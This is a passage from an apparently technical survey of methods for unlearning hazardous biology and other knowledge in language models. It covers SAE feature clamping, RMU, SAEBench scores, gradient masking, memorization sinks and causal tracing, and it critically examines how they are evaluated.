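A single feature affects only some of the questions, so Farrell and colleagues next clamped 10, 20 or 50 features at once. They used gemma-2-2b-it and a published Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3. They compared the results with those of RMU, the method the WMDP paper used to remove physics, law and economics from Zephyr-7B.

RMU retrains a few of the model's layers. It minimises

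average of ‖h′ − s·u‖² on the forget set + α × average of ‖h′ − h‖² on the retain set

where h is the original model's activations at a chosen layer, h′ is the retrained model's, u is a fixed random direction, s sets how far to push and α sets how much the retain set counts. The first term drags the activations for any biology text towards the same distant point, where later layers can do little with them. The second keeps other text as it was. In gemma-2b-it, the result was a model that chose option A on 62% of questions, compared with 25% before. This suggests that RMU left the model answering partly by habit.

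To measure side effects, Farrell and colleagues tested the model's accuracy on four MMLU subjects (US history, geography, college computer science and human aging), using the 300 questions that passed the same 24-order filter. They also measured how much the model's prediction error rose on 50,000 tokens of web text.

Clamping and RMU could remove similar amounts of hazardous biology. Clamping damaged performance on the MMLU subjects more than RMU did, but RMU seemed to do more damage on web text. Clamping 10 features worked better than clamping 20 or 50 when measured on web text, but the number of features made no clear difference on MMLU. The researchers concluded that clamping had side effects similar to or worse than RMU's, and that either the autoencoders or the intervention would have to improve a lot.

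### Detecting biology and pushing against it

An autoencoder feature's encoder determines when the feature fires, and its decoder supplies the direction d. In principle, clamping could work with a good encoder alone, even if d did not represent biology. The encoder would detect biology text, and any large vector would then disrupt the model's processing of it.

Farrell and colleagues tested whether the chosen features' directions mattered by keeping each feature's encoder but clamping a different, randomly selected feature whenever it fired. The directions mattered in gemma-2-2b-it, where the random ones removed much less biology knowledge and hurt performance on web text more. In gemma-2b-it, random directions worked as well as the real ones.

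Besides using a different model, gemma-2b-it, the researchers put the autoencoder halfway through the network instead of near the start, and they chose the features differently. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the correct answer on each WMDP-bio question, took the top 20, and checked whether clamping each one to −20 changed the answer. Then they discarded any that caused mistakes on MMLU. Features chosen this way have already been screened for firing on biology questions and rarely on others, which is enough for a detector. That may be why their directions mattered so little.

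So in one of the two models, clamping gave no evidence that the features' directions hold biology knowledge. It did show that the features detect biology text, but a simple classifier trained on the activations might detect it too.

### A benchmark for autoencoders

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) turned this experiment into one of eight scores for comparing sparse autoencoders. They trained over 200 autoencoders of seven types, mostly on a middle layer of either the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 or a small Pythia model.

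To compute the unlearning score, the benchmark tests each autoencoder at 16 settings, which combine two limits on how often a feature may fire on WikiText (0.1% and 1% of tokens), two numbers of features (10 and 20) and four clamping values (−25, −50, −100 and −200). The controls are the same four MMLU subjects, again filtered for questions that the model answers correctly in every order. The benchmark takes the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among the settings that keep accuracy on the controls above 0.99.

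Holding side effects to the same limit makes removals comparable across autoencoders. But with about 300 control questions, a minimum accuracy of 0.99 allows only about three mistakes. A setting that causes five is excluded, however much biology it removes, so one or two questions can change which setting qualifies.

None of the four control subjects is close to hazardous biology, except perhaps human aging. The features are also chosen by comparing biology papers with Wikipedia, so most of them probably respond to biology in general. An autoencoder could therefore score very well by badly damaging the model's knowledge of cells, medicine and evolution. Gabe M's grid would show this as heavy collateral damage, but SAEBench would barely detect it.

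### How the types of autoencoder ranked

Karvonen and colleagues report that ReLU autoencoders, the original type, did worse than newer types on five of the eight scores but about as well on unlearning. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features at the same time, did best overall and led on five scores, but not on unlearning.

This is surprising because three of those five scores measure something that ought to matter for unlearning:

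- Absorption tests for gaps in a feature. An autoencoder with separate features for "pig" and "mammal" may learn a mammal feature that fails to fire on pigs, because the pig feature already covers them.
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse, for example, profession with gender. It sets the gender features to zero and measures how much better the classifier becomes at recognising professions.
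- Targeted probe perturbation trains a classifier for each of several categories, sets one category's features to zero, and tests all the classifiers. It is a small version of the grid of subjects, with classifiers in place of exams.

Sparse autoencoders with nested features, such as Matryoshka, outperform other types by 30 to 40% on absorption and spurious correlation removal. If unlearning depended on how cleanly an autoencoder separates concepts, the same types should also do better at unlearning.

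Karvonen and colleagues offer a reason why it might not. Strongly clamping a few features can change a model's behaviour even if the concept is spread over many others. Setting features to zero is a stricter test, because the concept only disappears if the researcher has found all of its features, so they designed the second and third tests above around zeros. A strong clamp can also work when a feature misses some of the relevant tokens. If a biology feature misses a tenth of them, clamping it to −200 on the rest will probably still ruin the answer.

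The choice of layer had a much clearer effect. Earlier layers did best, while the unlearning score was close to zero at every dictionary size in Gemma Scope autoencoders for layer 19 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and layer 31 of the 9-billion-parameter version. A different SAEBench score, which measures how well a single feature identifies a known concept, rises in later layers, so the late features seem to detect concepts well and the low unlearning score probably has another cause. By the late layers, the model may already have copied the relevant information from the biology words to the final token, where it produces its answer. Clamping features on the biology words would then come too late. Karvonen and colleagues make the same argument about absorption, where removing features from the original word stops having any effect in later layers.

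The score also depends on one family of models, Gemma 2, and on one topic, because Gemma 2 did well enough for a meaningful test on only one of the existing unlearning datasets. The 16 settings may not include the best one for a given autoencoder. SAEBench tries only 10 and 20 features, but a later, wider search found that five worked best for this kind of clamping on gemma-2-2b-it.

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, reported unlearning scores for three types of autoencoder on four models, including Qwen3-4B, a newer model from Alibaba. Their own type lets a feature take negative as well as positive values, so one feature can represent "man" when positive and "woman" when negative. In layer 12 of Gemma 2, it scored 0.93, compared with 0.90 for JumpReLU (the type used in Gemma Scope) and 0.88 for TopK. In layer 14, JumpReLU scored highest at 0.94, compared with 0.91 and 0.89 for the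 other two.

These scores may be inverted. Zhu and colleagues say they subtracted the original score from 1 so that higher would mean better unlearning, but SAEBench's score already rises with better unlearning. If 0.93 meant strong unlearning, the model would have kept only 7% of its correct answers, far below the 25% expected from guessing. More likely, 0.93 is the share of correct answers that remained, and TopK unlearned the most in both layers. Either way, the three types were within 5 points of each other in each layer. The scores for Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small are even less informative, because both models do very badly on MMLU and can't have had many reliable answers to lose.

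### Clamping only when a text is about biology

Farrell and colleagues clamped a feature wherever it fired, even on a stray word in a history question. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, added a check on the whole text first. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, computes

ρ = share of the text's tokens on which at least one chosen feature fires

and compares it with a threshold, set so that only 5% of the WikiText passages exceed it. Below the threshold, the model runs normally. Above it, the method clamps every chosen feature on every token, including tokens on which the feature wasn't active.

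Suppose the threshold is 30% and a history question has 60 tokens, two of which activate a biology feature. The older rule clamps the feature at those two tokens, and the new rule does nothing. If 30 tokens in a 60-token biology question activate the feature, the older rule clamps it at those 30 and the new rule at all 60. The new rule interferes less with other subjects and more with biology. Because it rarely acts on other subjects, it can use a much larger clamp. The best setting was a clamp of −500 on 20 features.

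Muhamed and colleagues tested gemma-2-2b-it on the 522 WMDP-bio questions that it answered correctly in every order of the answer choices, and on 275 cybersecurity questions chosen the same way. For each method, they used the setting that removed the most correct answers on the target questions while keeping at least 99% of those on the MMLU controls. The table shows the share of correct answers that remained. Headroom is 75 points in every case.

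| Method | Biology answers kept (%) | Biology headroom lost | Cyber answers kept (%) | Cyber headroom lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamping wherever a feature fires | 59.2 | 54% | 52.7 | 63% |
| RMU | 50.0 | 67% | 88.0 | 16% |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.6 | 94% | 26.7 | 98% |

Four other methods that change the model's weights, including one that trains it to predict biology text badly, left at least 95% of the biology answers in place. Muhamed and colleagues listed 48 settings to try for the guardrails, compared with 150 for the older clamping rule and 280 for RMU, so extra tuning does not explain the guardrails' advantage.

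The guardrails also chose features differently, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the new clamping rule. The selection method computes each feature's average squared activation, f², on the forget set and the retain set. It keeps the 5% of features with the highest ratio of forget average to retain average, then picks those with the highest forget average. An experiment tested the two changes separately. Under the old clamping rule, switching to the new selection lowered WMDP-bio accuracy by 8% on average at the same clamping values. With the new selection held fixed, the old rule removed the biology at clamps beyond −100 but also lowered MMLU accuracy, while the new rule removed as much or more and kept MMLU above 99%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the new rule for when to clamp.

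Muhamed and colleagues justify their selection with a theorem. If a feature's effect on the output is linear, with random noise of constant size, then setting the feature to zero changes the output distribution by an amount proportional to

‖u‖² × average of f²

where u measures how strongly the output responds to the feature. Since u is the same on both sets, it cancels in the ratio. But the guardrails set features to −500, not zero. As the paper notes, f² then becomes (f + c)². For an activation of 5, that is 505² instead of 5², and it would hardly change if the activation were 1 or 10. What matters then is u, which the selection method never measures. The theorem supports choosing features that fire on biology and rarely elsewhere, but it says little about which of them will do the most when clamped.

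### What the guardrails detect

The guardrails resemble Key Space Detection because both act only when a text looks like the forget set. The guardrails make the model answer wrongly instead of refusing, but much of their success still depends on recognising the kind of question.

The choice of controls makes recognition easier. For hazardous biology, the MMLU controls again leave out biology. For cybersecurity, Muhamed and colleagues replaced college computer science, the control closest to the target, with college biology, so a detector that fires on everything about computers could get a perfect score. Knowing whether the guardrails spare ordinary biology and programming would be more useful than a slightly higher score on US history.

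In another experiment, Muhamed and colleagues chose features without any forget or retain data. They searched Neuronpedia, a website with automatic descriptions of autoencoder features, for the terms "Biology" and "Cybersecurity" and took 20 features for each. With the threshold tuned by hand, this method still did better than RMU and the older clamping rule. The descriptions must then be roughly right about when the features fire, which is some evidence that the features are fairly monosemantic. The result doesn't show whether the model stores its knowledge of biology in those features.

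The other experiment used MUSE, an unlearning benchmark. In one part of it, the forget and retain sets both consist of BBC news articles from the same distribution. After the researchers trained the model on the articles, the guardrails cut its score on questions about the forget set by 98.5%, and its score on the retain set by only 4.2%. This is impressive filtering, but no obvious concept separates one sample of BBC articles from another. The 20 features presumably picked up names and topics that happened to be more common in one sample. If so, a method can pass a demanding removal test using features that don't correspond to any sensible concept of what it removed.

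### Clamping a feature that has nothing to do with biology

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, separated the detector from the intervention more fully. They used the base version of Gemma 2 and a dictionary for layer 7. They chose features by comparing hazardous biology papers with harmless ones instead of with Wikipedia, which should favour features specific to the hazardous material.

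The first method, Clamp Prime, raises the activation needed to trigger the clamp slightly above zero, to avoid false alarms. The second, Refusal Clamp, uses ten chosen biology features only as a trigger. When any of them fires, the method clamps a different feature to −500. Neuronpedia labels that feature as related to refusing requests. If the label is right, a negative value should make the model less likely to refuse. Either way, the clamped feature was not chosen for any connection with biology.

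They scored accuracy on all 1,273 WMDP-bio questions and on about 725 MMLU questions, without filtering. They combined the two into a number they call alignment:

alignment = retention on MMLU × (1 − retention on WMDP-bio)

where retention is the share of the original margin above 25% that survives.

| Method | WMDP-bio (%) | MMLU (%) | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 58.6 | 57.1 | 0 |
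| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 | 0.807 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9 | 55.2 | 0.796 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2 | 53.5 | 0.823 |

Refusal Clamp removed the most biology, although the feature it clamped had no evident link to the subject. A large enough push in an unrelated direction can produce a near-perfect removal, provided the method can detect when to push. The random directions in gemma-2b-it showed the same thing, but this result is more striking because Refusal Clamp used features with different labels for detecting when to push and for the push itself.

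Khoriaty and colleagues claim fewer side effects than RMU, but their own results contradict this. RMU did not lower the MMLU score at all, while Refusal Clamp lowered it by 3.6 points, or about 26 questions. Refusal Clamp ranks higher only because the formula lets extra forgetting of hazardous biology offset the loss of other knowledge. SAEBench's rule, which accepts almost no side effects, would disqualify both clamping settings in the table, and RMU would win. The comparison also isn't quite even, because RMU's retain set was Wikipedia and included no harmless biology papers.

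### A score for the rule as well as the features

The same autoencoder can get different unlearning scores depending on how its features are selected and clamped. On gemma-2-2b-it, the older clamping rule left 59% of the correct answers and the guardrails left 30%, with the same allowance for side effects. Part of that gap comes from better feature selection, but the full gap is about six times as large as the widest one Zhu and colleagues found between types of autoencoder in either layer of Gemma 2. When the clamping rule matters this much, the score can't show whether the features are good or bad.

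SAEBench partly avoids this problem by using one rule for every autoencoder, so differences between autoencoders can't come from differences in the rule. But a ranking under one rule may not hold under another. The older rule penalizes a feature that occasionally fires on the wrong text, while the guardrails rule mostly doesn't. The same rule may also mean different things for different types of autoencoder. Most types don't produce negative values, but in Zhu and colleagues' type a negative value can stand for an opposite concept. Neither SAEBench nor the work on guardrails scored several types of autoencoder under both rules, so these results don't show whether the ranking would hold.

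A better benchmark would test several dictionaries with each of several clamping rules and check which rankings stay the same. One rule should set features to zero, since only that rule removes something without adding anything. The benchmark would also need a baseline without an autoencoder, in which an ordinary classifier detects biology text and a large random vector is then added to the model's activations. If this baseline did as well as clamping, the unlearning score would be measuring how easy it is to recognise biology text.

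## Models trained with known degrees of separation

SAEBench scores an autoencoder by how well clamping its features removes biology from Gemma 2 without damaging the model's other knowledge, but nobody knows how well any method could do this. If much of what Gemma 2 uses for biology also serves medicine and chemistry, even a perfect autoencoder would get a mediocre score. The pruning and Monet experiments have the same problem.

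Another interpretability method can't supply the missing answer. If we treat its estimate of how much each weight contributes to biology answers as the truth, we test only whether two methods agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues point out this circularity in *LACUNA* (2026).

Researchers can instead control the separation during training. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt trained six models that differ in how far biology is separated from other knowledge, then unlearned biology in each and measured the collateral damage.

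### Reserving part of a model for biology

The researchers controlled the separation with selective gradient masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) as a way to remove dangerous knowledge. The models have 254 million parameters and 16 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 4,096 neurons. Before training, they reserved one head and 64 neurons in every layer for biology, about 2% of the layer's weights.

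In ordinary training, the model predicts the next token, and the training program computes a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the error. Selective gradient masking treats the training text in three ways:

- On articles labelled as biology, the model runs normally, but the program sets the gradient to zero for every weight outside the reserved part. The rest of the model helps make the prediction but learns nothing from the article.
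- On a random tenth of the other articles, the program sets the reserved weights to zero while the model runs. The rest of the model therefore learns to manage without them.
- On the remaining nine tenths of the other articles, training is normal and any weight can change.

After training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved weights to zero permanently. If the method has worked, this removes biology and little else.

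Labels are never perfect. For example, an article about a hospital may contain plenty of biology but not be labelled as biology. The method can tolerate such errors because of an effect called absorption. Once labelled text has started to fill the reserved weights, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes those weights too. Shilov and colleagues measured absorption by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish. Spanish was the target for removal, and they deliberately left some of it unlabelled. One model's training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the removal, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model. Larger models leaked less, although the largest in this test had only 64 million parameters.

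An earlier version of the method, in *Gradient Routing* (2024), needed even less labelling. It used 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "PCR", in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Even after retraining on virology text, the model's loss (average prediction error) was 0.182 higher on WMDP's biology papers and 0.032 higher on general web text.

### What deleting the reserved weights removed

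Shilov and colleagues trained models on English Wikipedia, where biology makes up 3.7% of the tokens. They compared their method with filtering, which leaves the unwanted articles out of training. One filter removed articles on biology, and a stricter one also removed those on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

Raw losses are hard to interpret, so they expressed the penalty as how much less training computation an ordinary model would need to predict the same text equally well. A 99% penalty means the model does no better than an ordinary one trained with 1% of the computation.

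| Test text | Selective gradient masking | Biology filtered out | Related subjects filtered out too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Related subjects | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The filtered models have negative penalties on general knowledge because they spent the computation saved on biology on other articles.

Deleting about 2% of each layer left the model with slightly less knowledge of biology than a model that had never seen a biology article. Retraining on a mixture of biology and other text took 350 steps to restore that knowledge, the same as for the strict filter, while a model unlearned with RMU needed only 50. So a language model can be trained to store nearly all of its biology knowledge in a small, known set of units, but this doesn't show that an ordinary model does so.

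The forcing also kept the model from learning biology well, which the table does not show. The model's biology penalty was already 85% before the deletion. Shilov and colleagues tried a looser version with 256 reserved neurons per layer, in which biology text could also change the token embeddings and the neurons' output weights. Its biology penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after. Either 64 neurons per layer are too few for biology, or learning it well requires changing weights that other subjects use.

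Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) developed the idea further in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* by adding a small separate module for each target subject. In a model with 800 million parameters, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language rarer than Python or Java. Switching off a module had about the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. This held in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

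They also ran a small test on children's stories. Without the module for stories about deadlines, the model predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model that had completed 61% of its training. Filtering those stories out of the training data gave a similar figure, 65%. Both figures are far above zero because a model can learn most of the same English from stories on other topics.

Anthropic, which contributed to this work, cautions that the researchers measured only next-token prediction and that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

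### Grading the separation

Wybitul and colleagues used selective gradient masking only to produce models with different amounts of separation. They then applied ordinary unlearning methods, without specifying which weights were reserved, instead of deleting those weights.

The six models trained with masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their steps, and normally before that. Scattering the masked steps through training would not have produced a gradual scale because, with absorption, even a small share of masked steps separates biology strongly.

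To check that the separation really varied, the researchers ran texts from different subjects through each model and averaged its final-layer activations over each text. This turns every text into a point, and every subject into a cloud of points. They compared the clouds using three measures:

- The variance entanglement score compares the spread within each cloud with the distance between the clouds.
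- Maximum mean discrepancy transforms the points so that differences in the clouds' shapes count too, then measures the distance between the two averages.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to match the other, averaged over random directions.

All three showed biology moving away from other subjects as the share of masked steps grew. The biggest jump was between 40% and 60%, so the six models form two groups of three, one less separated and one more separated. This may be because the learning rate falls during training, which leaves little room for a model's internal structure to change if masking starts near the end.

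As a control, the team compared medicine, chemistry and environment articles with the other non-biology articles. The masking treated both groups alike, and the separation between them was only a quarter to a third of that between biology and the rest. This small separation probably arose because absorption drew the biology in medical articles into the reserved weights.

These measures show where the model places each kind of text in its last layer, but not which weights produced those positions. The same weights could produce two widely separated clusters. The masking is the reason to expect separate weights as well.

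### The cost of forgetting

The team applied three unlearning methods to every model. RMU was one. Weighted gradient ascent makes the model worse at biology while continuing to train it on other text. It minimises

retain loss − λ × weighted biology loss

where λ sets the balance, and tokens that the model predicts confidently count for more. Weight divergence regularization instead minimises

retain loss − λ × distance of the weights from their original values

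Different models reach different levels of forgetting, so Wybitul and colleagues compared the damage at the point where biology loss had risen by 0.4, which multiplies the model's perplexity on biology by about 1.5. The table compares the three most separated models with the one trained without any masking.

| Method | Damage to unrelated subjects | Damage to medicine, chemistry and environment |
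|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear difference |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping error ranges | Slightly lower, with overlapping error ranges |

Under weighted gradient ascent, the results split into the same two groups as the separation measures. RMU's results fit less well, because the model with 20% masked steps did about as well as the most separated ones although its separation had hardly changed. RMU also did very little damage to retained knowledge in any of the models, about a hundredth as much as weight divergence regularization, so a factor of 4 makes little practical difference there.

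Weight divergence regularization probably benefits less from separation because its formula has no term for biology. It pushes all the weights away from their original values and relies on retain text to repair the damage. The model's knowledge of biology fades because no retain text restores it. The reserved weights are only about 2% of each layer, so most of the change falls on weights used for other subjects, however well biology is separated. The other two methods use biology text to decide what to change, so they can benefit when biology has its own weights.

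*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) had earlier found similar evidence by varying the data instead of the model. Every unlearning method it tested did worse when the forget and retain sets were more entangled in the model's internal representations. But changing the forget set changes which examples the model has to forget, and some may be harder to forget for reasons other than entanglement. Keeping the text fixed and changing the model avoids this problem.

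### What else the masking changed

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the masking may have changed more than the separation. Most obviously, it may have affected how well the models knew biology before unlearning. Shilov and colleagues' fully masked model had learned biology poorly, and the fully masked model here uses the same reserved weights. The six models started with different losses, so the team measured changes from each model's own starting point.

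That correction may not be enough. A model that starts with a high biology loss has learned less biology, and a further rise of 0.4 removes a smaller share of it. The most separated models could therefore look easier to unlearn partly because there was less to remove. However, both the fully masked model and the one with 60% masked steps were in the better group, even though the latter had trained normally for the first 40% of steps and had probably learned more biology.

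A fairer comparison would set the same relative target for every model, such as halfway from its starting loss to that of a model trained without biology. This is the same correction as dividing an MMLU drop by the headroom.

The published training settings list 9,689 steps with a batch size of 16, which comes to about 160 million tokens, or 4% of Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues used a batch size of 512. The figure of 16 may be the batch size on each graphics card, but if it is the total, none of the six models had much chance to learn biology.

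The team also trained only one model at each level of masking. They ran each unlearning setting five times, but those repeats don't measure how much the results would change if they retrained the models. If masking had no effect, the three most masked models would still be the best three by chance one time in twenty.

### Inferring separation from damage

The experiment shows that changing the separation changes the damage, but a researcher running a removal test has to infer the separation from the damage. That inference is reasonable when two models have learned from the same data and the researcher uses the same removal method on both. If one model then loses less of the knowledge it was supposed to keep, at the same level of forgetting, it is probably more separated, unless it knew less about the target to begin with.

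The comparisons between Monet, which gets its separation from its architecture, and other models don't meet these conditions. A fourfold difference in damage also doesn't mean a fourfold difference in separation, because the same models differed by a factor of 4 under one method and 1.3 under weight divergence regularization. A researcher who had tried only weight divergence regularization might have concluded that separation hardly matters.

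Separation also doesn't make individual units monosemantic. Selective gradient masking puts Wikipedia's coverage of all of biology, including enzymes, birds and evolution, into 64 neurons per layer. If superposition works as *Toy Models of Superposition* describes, these neurons should be more polysemantic than usual. Deleting all of them would still remove biology cleanly, as with the unit for mitochondria and frogs in the earlier toy model.

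### Memorization Sinks

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) built a different kind of separation into their models. They wanted to delete texts the models had memorised word for word, while keeping the general language ability gained from the same texts.

The first experiments used ordinary models trained on children's stories, in which 100 memorised items each appeared 128 times. In one dataset these items were normal stories, and in the other they included strings of random tokens. Removing the items with two methods that find the neurons responsible for memorisation damaged general ability more when the items were normal stories. This is probably because a model memorises a normal story partly with the mechanisms it uses for all stories.

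Next they tried gradient masking, in which repeated stories changed only one set of neurons, the memorisation neurons, and all other text changed only the rest. The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one. Deleting the memorisation neurons also made it worse at predicting new stories, even though those neurons had learned only from repeated stories.

This happens because the two sets of neurons adapt to each other. Suppose a word needs a score of 3 in some ordinary sentence, and the memorisation neurons happen to add 2. Training teaches the other neurons to add only 1. Deleting the memorisation neurons then leaves the word with a score of 1. Ghosal and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple linear network. If training continues for N steps after the memorised example, the difference between the network after deletion and one that never saw the example is at least

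N γ (1 − γ)ᴺ c² ‖x‖

where γ is the learning rate, x is the input, and c is the smallest similarity between any two training texts. As long as all the texts have something in common, deletion can't exactly reproduce the network that never saw the example. Localised knowledge is therefore not always cleanly removable. Shilov and colleagues' method partly guards against this by switching off the reserved weights on a tenth of the other articles.

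Memorization Sinks goes further by choosing which neurons to switch on for each text. In the main small-scale test, all texts used 70% of the neurons in each feed-forward layer. The other 30% were sinks. The method used each text's identification number to choose 30% of these sinks to switch on, so a repeated text always used the same ones.

The shared neurons can learn from every text and can also memorise, but each new story tends to overwrite what they memorised from the last. A story's sinks keep what they learned because they are switched off for most other texts. The sinks soon predict the story well, which leaves little error for the shared neurons to learn from.

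Deleting the sinks removed much of the memorisation, but not all of it. In the small test, an ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories was close to zero. In the model with sinks, deleting them raised the loss to about 66% of what it would have been without memorisation. Ghosal and colleagues then trained a model with 360 million parameters on 1 billion tokens and one with 1.7 billion parameters on 2 billion tokens, mostly of general text. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories, and the models predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models did. In the small test, the method still worked when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong identification number, but it worked much less well at 50%.

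Ghosal and colleagues suggest that labelling texts by topic could let the sinks collect whole subjects instead of exact wording. They haven't tested this, and their explanation of the method gives a reason to doubt it. Shared neurons lose a story's exact wording because training on other texts overwrites it. Facts about cells and evolution recur in many texts, including some that nobody would label as biology, so the shared neurons would keep relearning them.

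## Whether success depends on choosing the right location

When researchers reserve weights for biology during training, they know which weights to target. In an ordinary model they have to guess where the knowledge is stored, and they usually treat successful unlearning as a sign that they guessed correctly. But success isn't evidence of location if unlearning works just as well on randomly chosen parts of the model. Pochinkov and Schoots checked for this by also deleting random neurons, but many later experiments lack this control.

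### Tracing a fact and editing it

The doubt began in model editing, which changes single facts instead of removing whole subjects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether causal tracing, a popular way of locating a fact, predicts where an edit will work. Causal tracing has four steps:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the probability of the right answer, which was 0.923 in one example.
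2. Add random noise to the model's representation of the words "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but at one token and a few neighbouring layers, copy in the activations from the clean run.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability comes back:

tracing effect = (p restored − p noisy) / (p clean − p noisy)

If the copied activations bring the probability of "Seattle" back to 0.5, the effect is 0.54. A large effect means those activations carry information about the fact.

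The team used an editing method called ROME to replace 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already produced correctly with falsehoods. Each edit changed one feed-forward layer, and the team tried nine layers. If tracing finds the place to intervene, edits should work best where the tracing effect is large. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

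These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the edits worked even in layers where tracing had found little of the fact, which makes it hard to infer a fact's location from a successful edit.

Erasing a fact is closer to unlearning than replacing it is, so Hase and colleagues also tried lowering the probability of the true answer. They tested this and other variants with four editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning. Success varied more here, and the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation. Adding the tracing effect still explained at most 3.2 percentage points more.

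Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, although only some do. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contributed. On this view, tracing shows where information passes through the model and editing shows where a change can alter the answer, so a successful edit adds no evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

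### Planting knowledge in a known place

Causal tracing might be bad at finding facts. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) addressed this possibility in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by choosing where the model would store the knowledge.

They began with three existing methods for choosing what to retrain. The questions came from TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about invented authors, and the models had to forget a tenth of them. Each method ranked the neurons' output vectors, the v's in the formula for a feed-forward layer:

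- Activations ranks a vector by its length multiplied by how active its neuron is on the forget answers.
- MemFlex looks for vectors that forget-set training would change a lot, and in a different direction from retain-set training.
- WAGLE estimates how much changing a vector would help forgetting, with a penalty for interference with the retain set.

The team retrained only the top 10% of vectors, using a method that makes the answers to be forgotten less likely than they were in the original model. As a control, they retrained a random 10%.

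The researchers scored each model by how much of an answer it has to see before it can complete the rest word for word. A model that needs three tenths of the answer scores about 0.7. They then blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in different proportions and plotted forgetting against retention for each blend. They used the area under the resulting curve to compare the methods across all levels of damage.

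| Vectors retrained | Area, Llama 3.1 8B | Area, OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |

The random vectors did best in both models. They also did best on a second measure, which is how much a model has forgotten by the time its general performance has dropped by 5%. In follow-up tests on Llama with fewer vectors or with RMU, WAGLE was slightly ahead on area but still behind on the second measure.

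All three methods could have picked the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues then planted the knowledge:

1. They trained a reference model on the retain questions only.
2. They picked 10% of the output vectors at random and trained the model on the forget set, letting only those vectors change.
3. They unlearned the forget set twice, once by retraining the vectors that held it and once by retraining a different random 10%.

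Four unlearning methods, two models and two measures gave 16 comparisons. Retraining the right vectors had the better average in nine, and retraining the wrong ones in seven. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.31. The team used only five random seeds, so they could have missed an advantage, but it would have to be very small because the average areas for the right and wrong vectors differed by less than 0.02 in every comparison.

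Training only on the model's final answers may have kept the unlearning methods from benefiting from the correct location. Lee and colleagues therefore trained each feed-forward layer directly to match its output in the reference model. The wrong vectors could reproduce those outputs about as well as the right ones.

Planting knowledge in a model is an artificial way to teach it. Ordinary training adjusts all the weights at once and might produce knowledge that is harder to override from elsewhere in the model. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they also left out attention layers. LACUNA, by Boglioni and colleagues, controls location more finely by assigning knowledge to individual weights instead of whole neurons.

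### Why fine-tuning works almost anywhere

A little algebra explains how retraining the wrong vectors can succeed. Write each neuron's contribution to a feed-forward layer as a·v, its activation times its output vector. Suppose planting a fact changed the vectors in a set T, each by some amount δ. On a question about that fact, the layer's output shifts by the sum of a·δ over T. Fine-tuning a different set R, changing each of its vectors by ε, cancels the shift if

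sum of a·ε over R = −(sum of a·δ over T)

on the forget questions, and if the left-hand side stays near zero on other text. The neurons in R don't need to have held the fact. They only need to be active on the right questions, and a set containing a tenth of the model's neurons will include plenty that are.

Suppose neuron 1 adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and neuron 2 is active on the same question but has no effect on that score. Fine-tuning can make neuron 2 subtract 3, so the model stops giving the answer even though neuron 1 still adds 3. Deleting neuron 2 from the original model would have left the score at 3.

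In Lee and colleagues' planted models, undoing what the model learned depends entirely on choosing the right location, but location makes no detectable difference to fine-tuning. Before unlearning, each planted model differs from its reference model only in the planted vectors. Setting those vectors back to their earlier values would therefore recover the reference model exactly, while setting back any others would change nothing.

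Ordinary models show a similar contrast. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) found hundreds of individual vectors that each encode a concept in two open models, judging each vector by the words it promotes. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect while the model ran, but ablating the vectors directly removed the associated knowledge.

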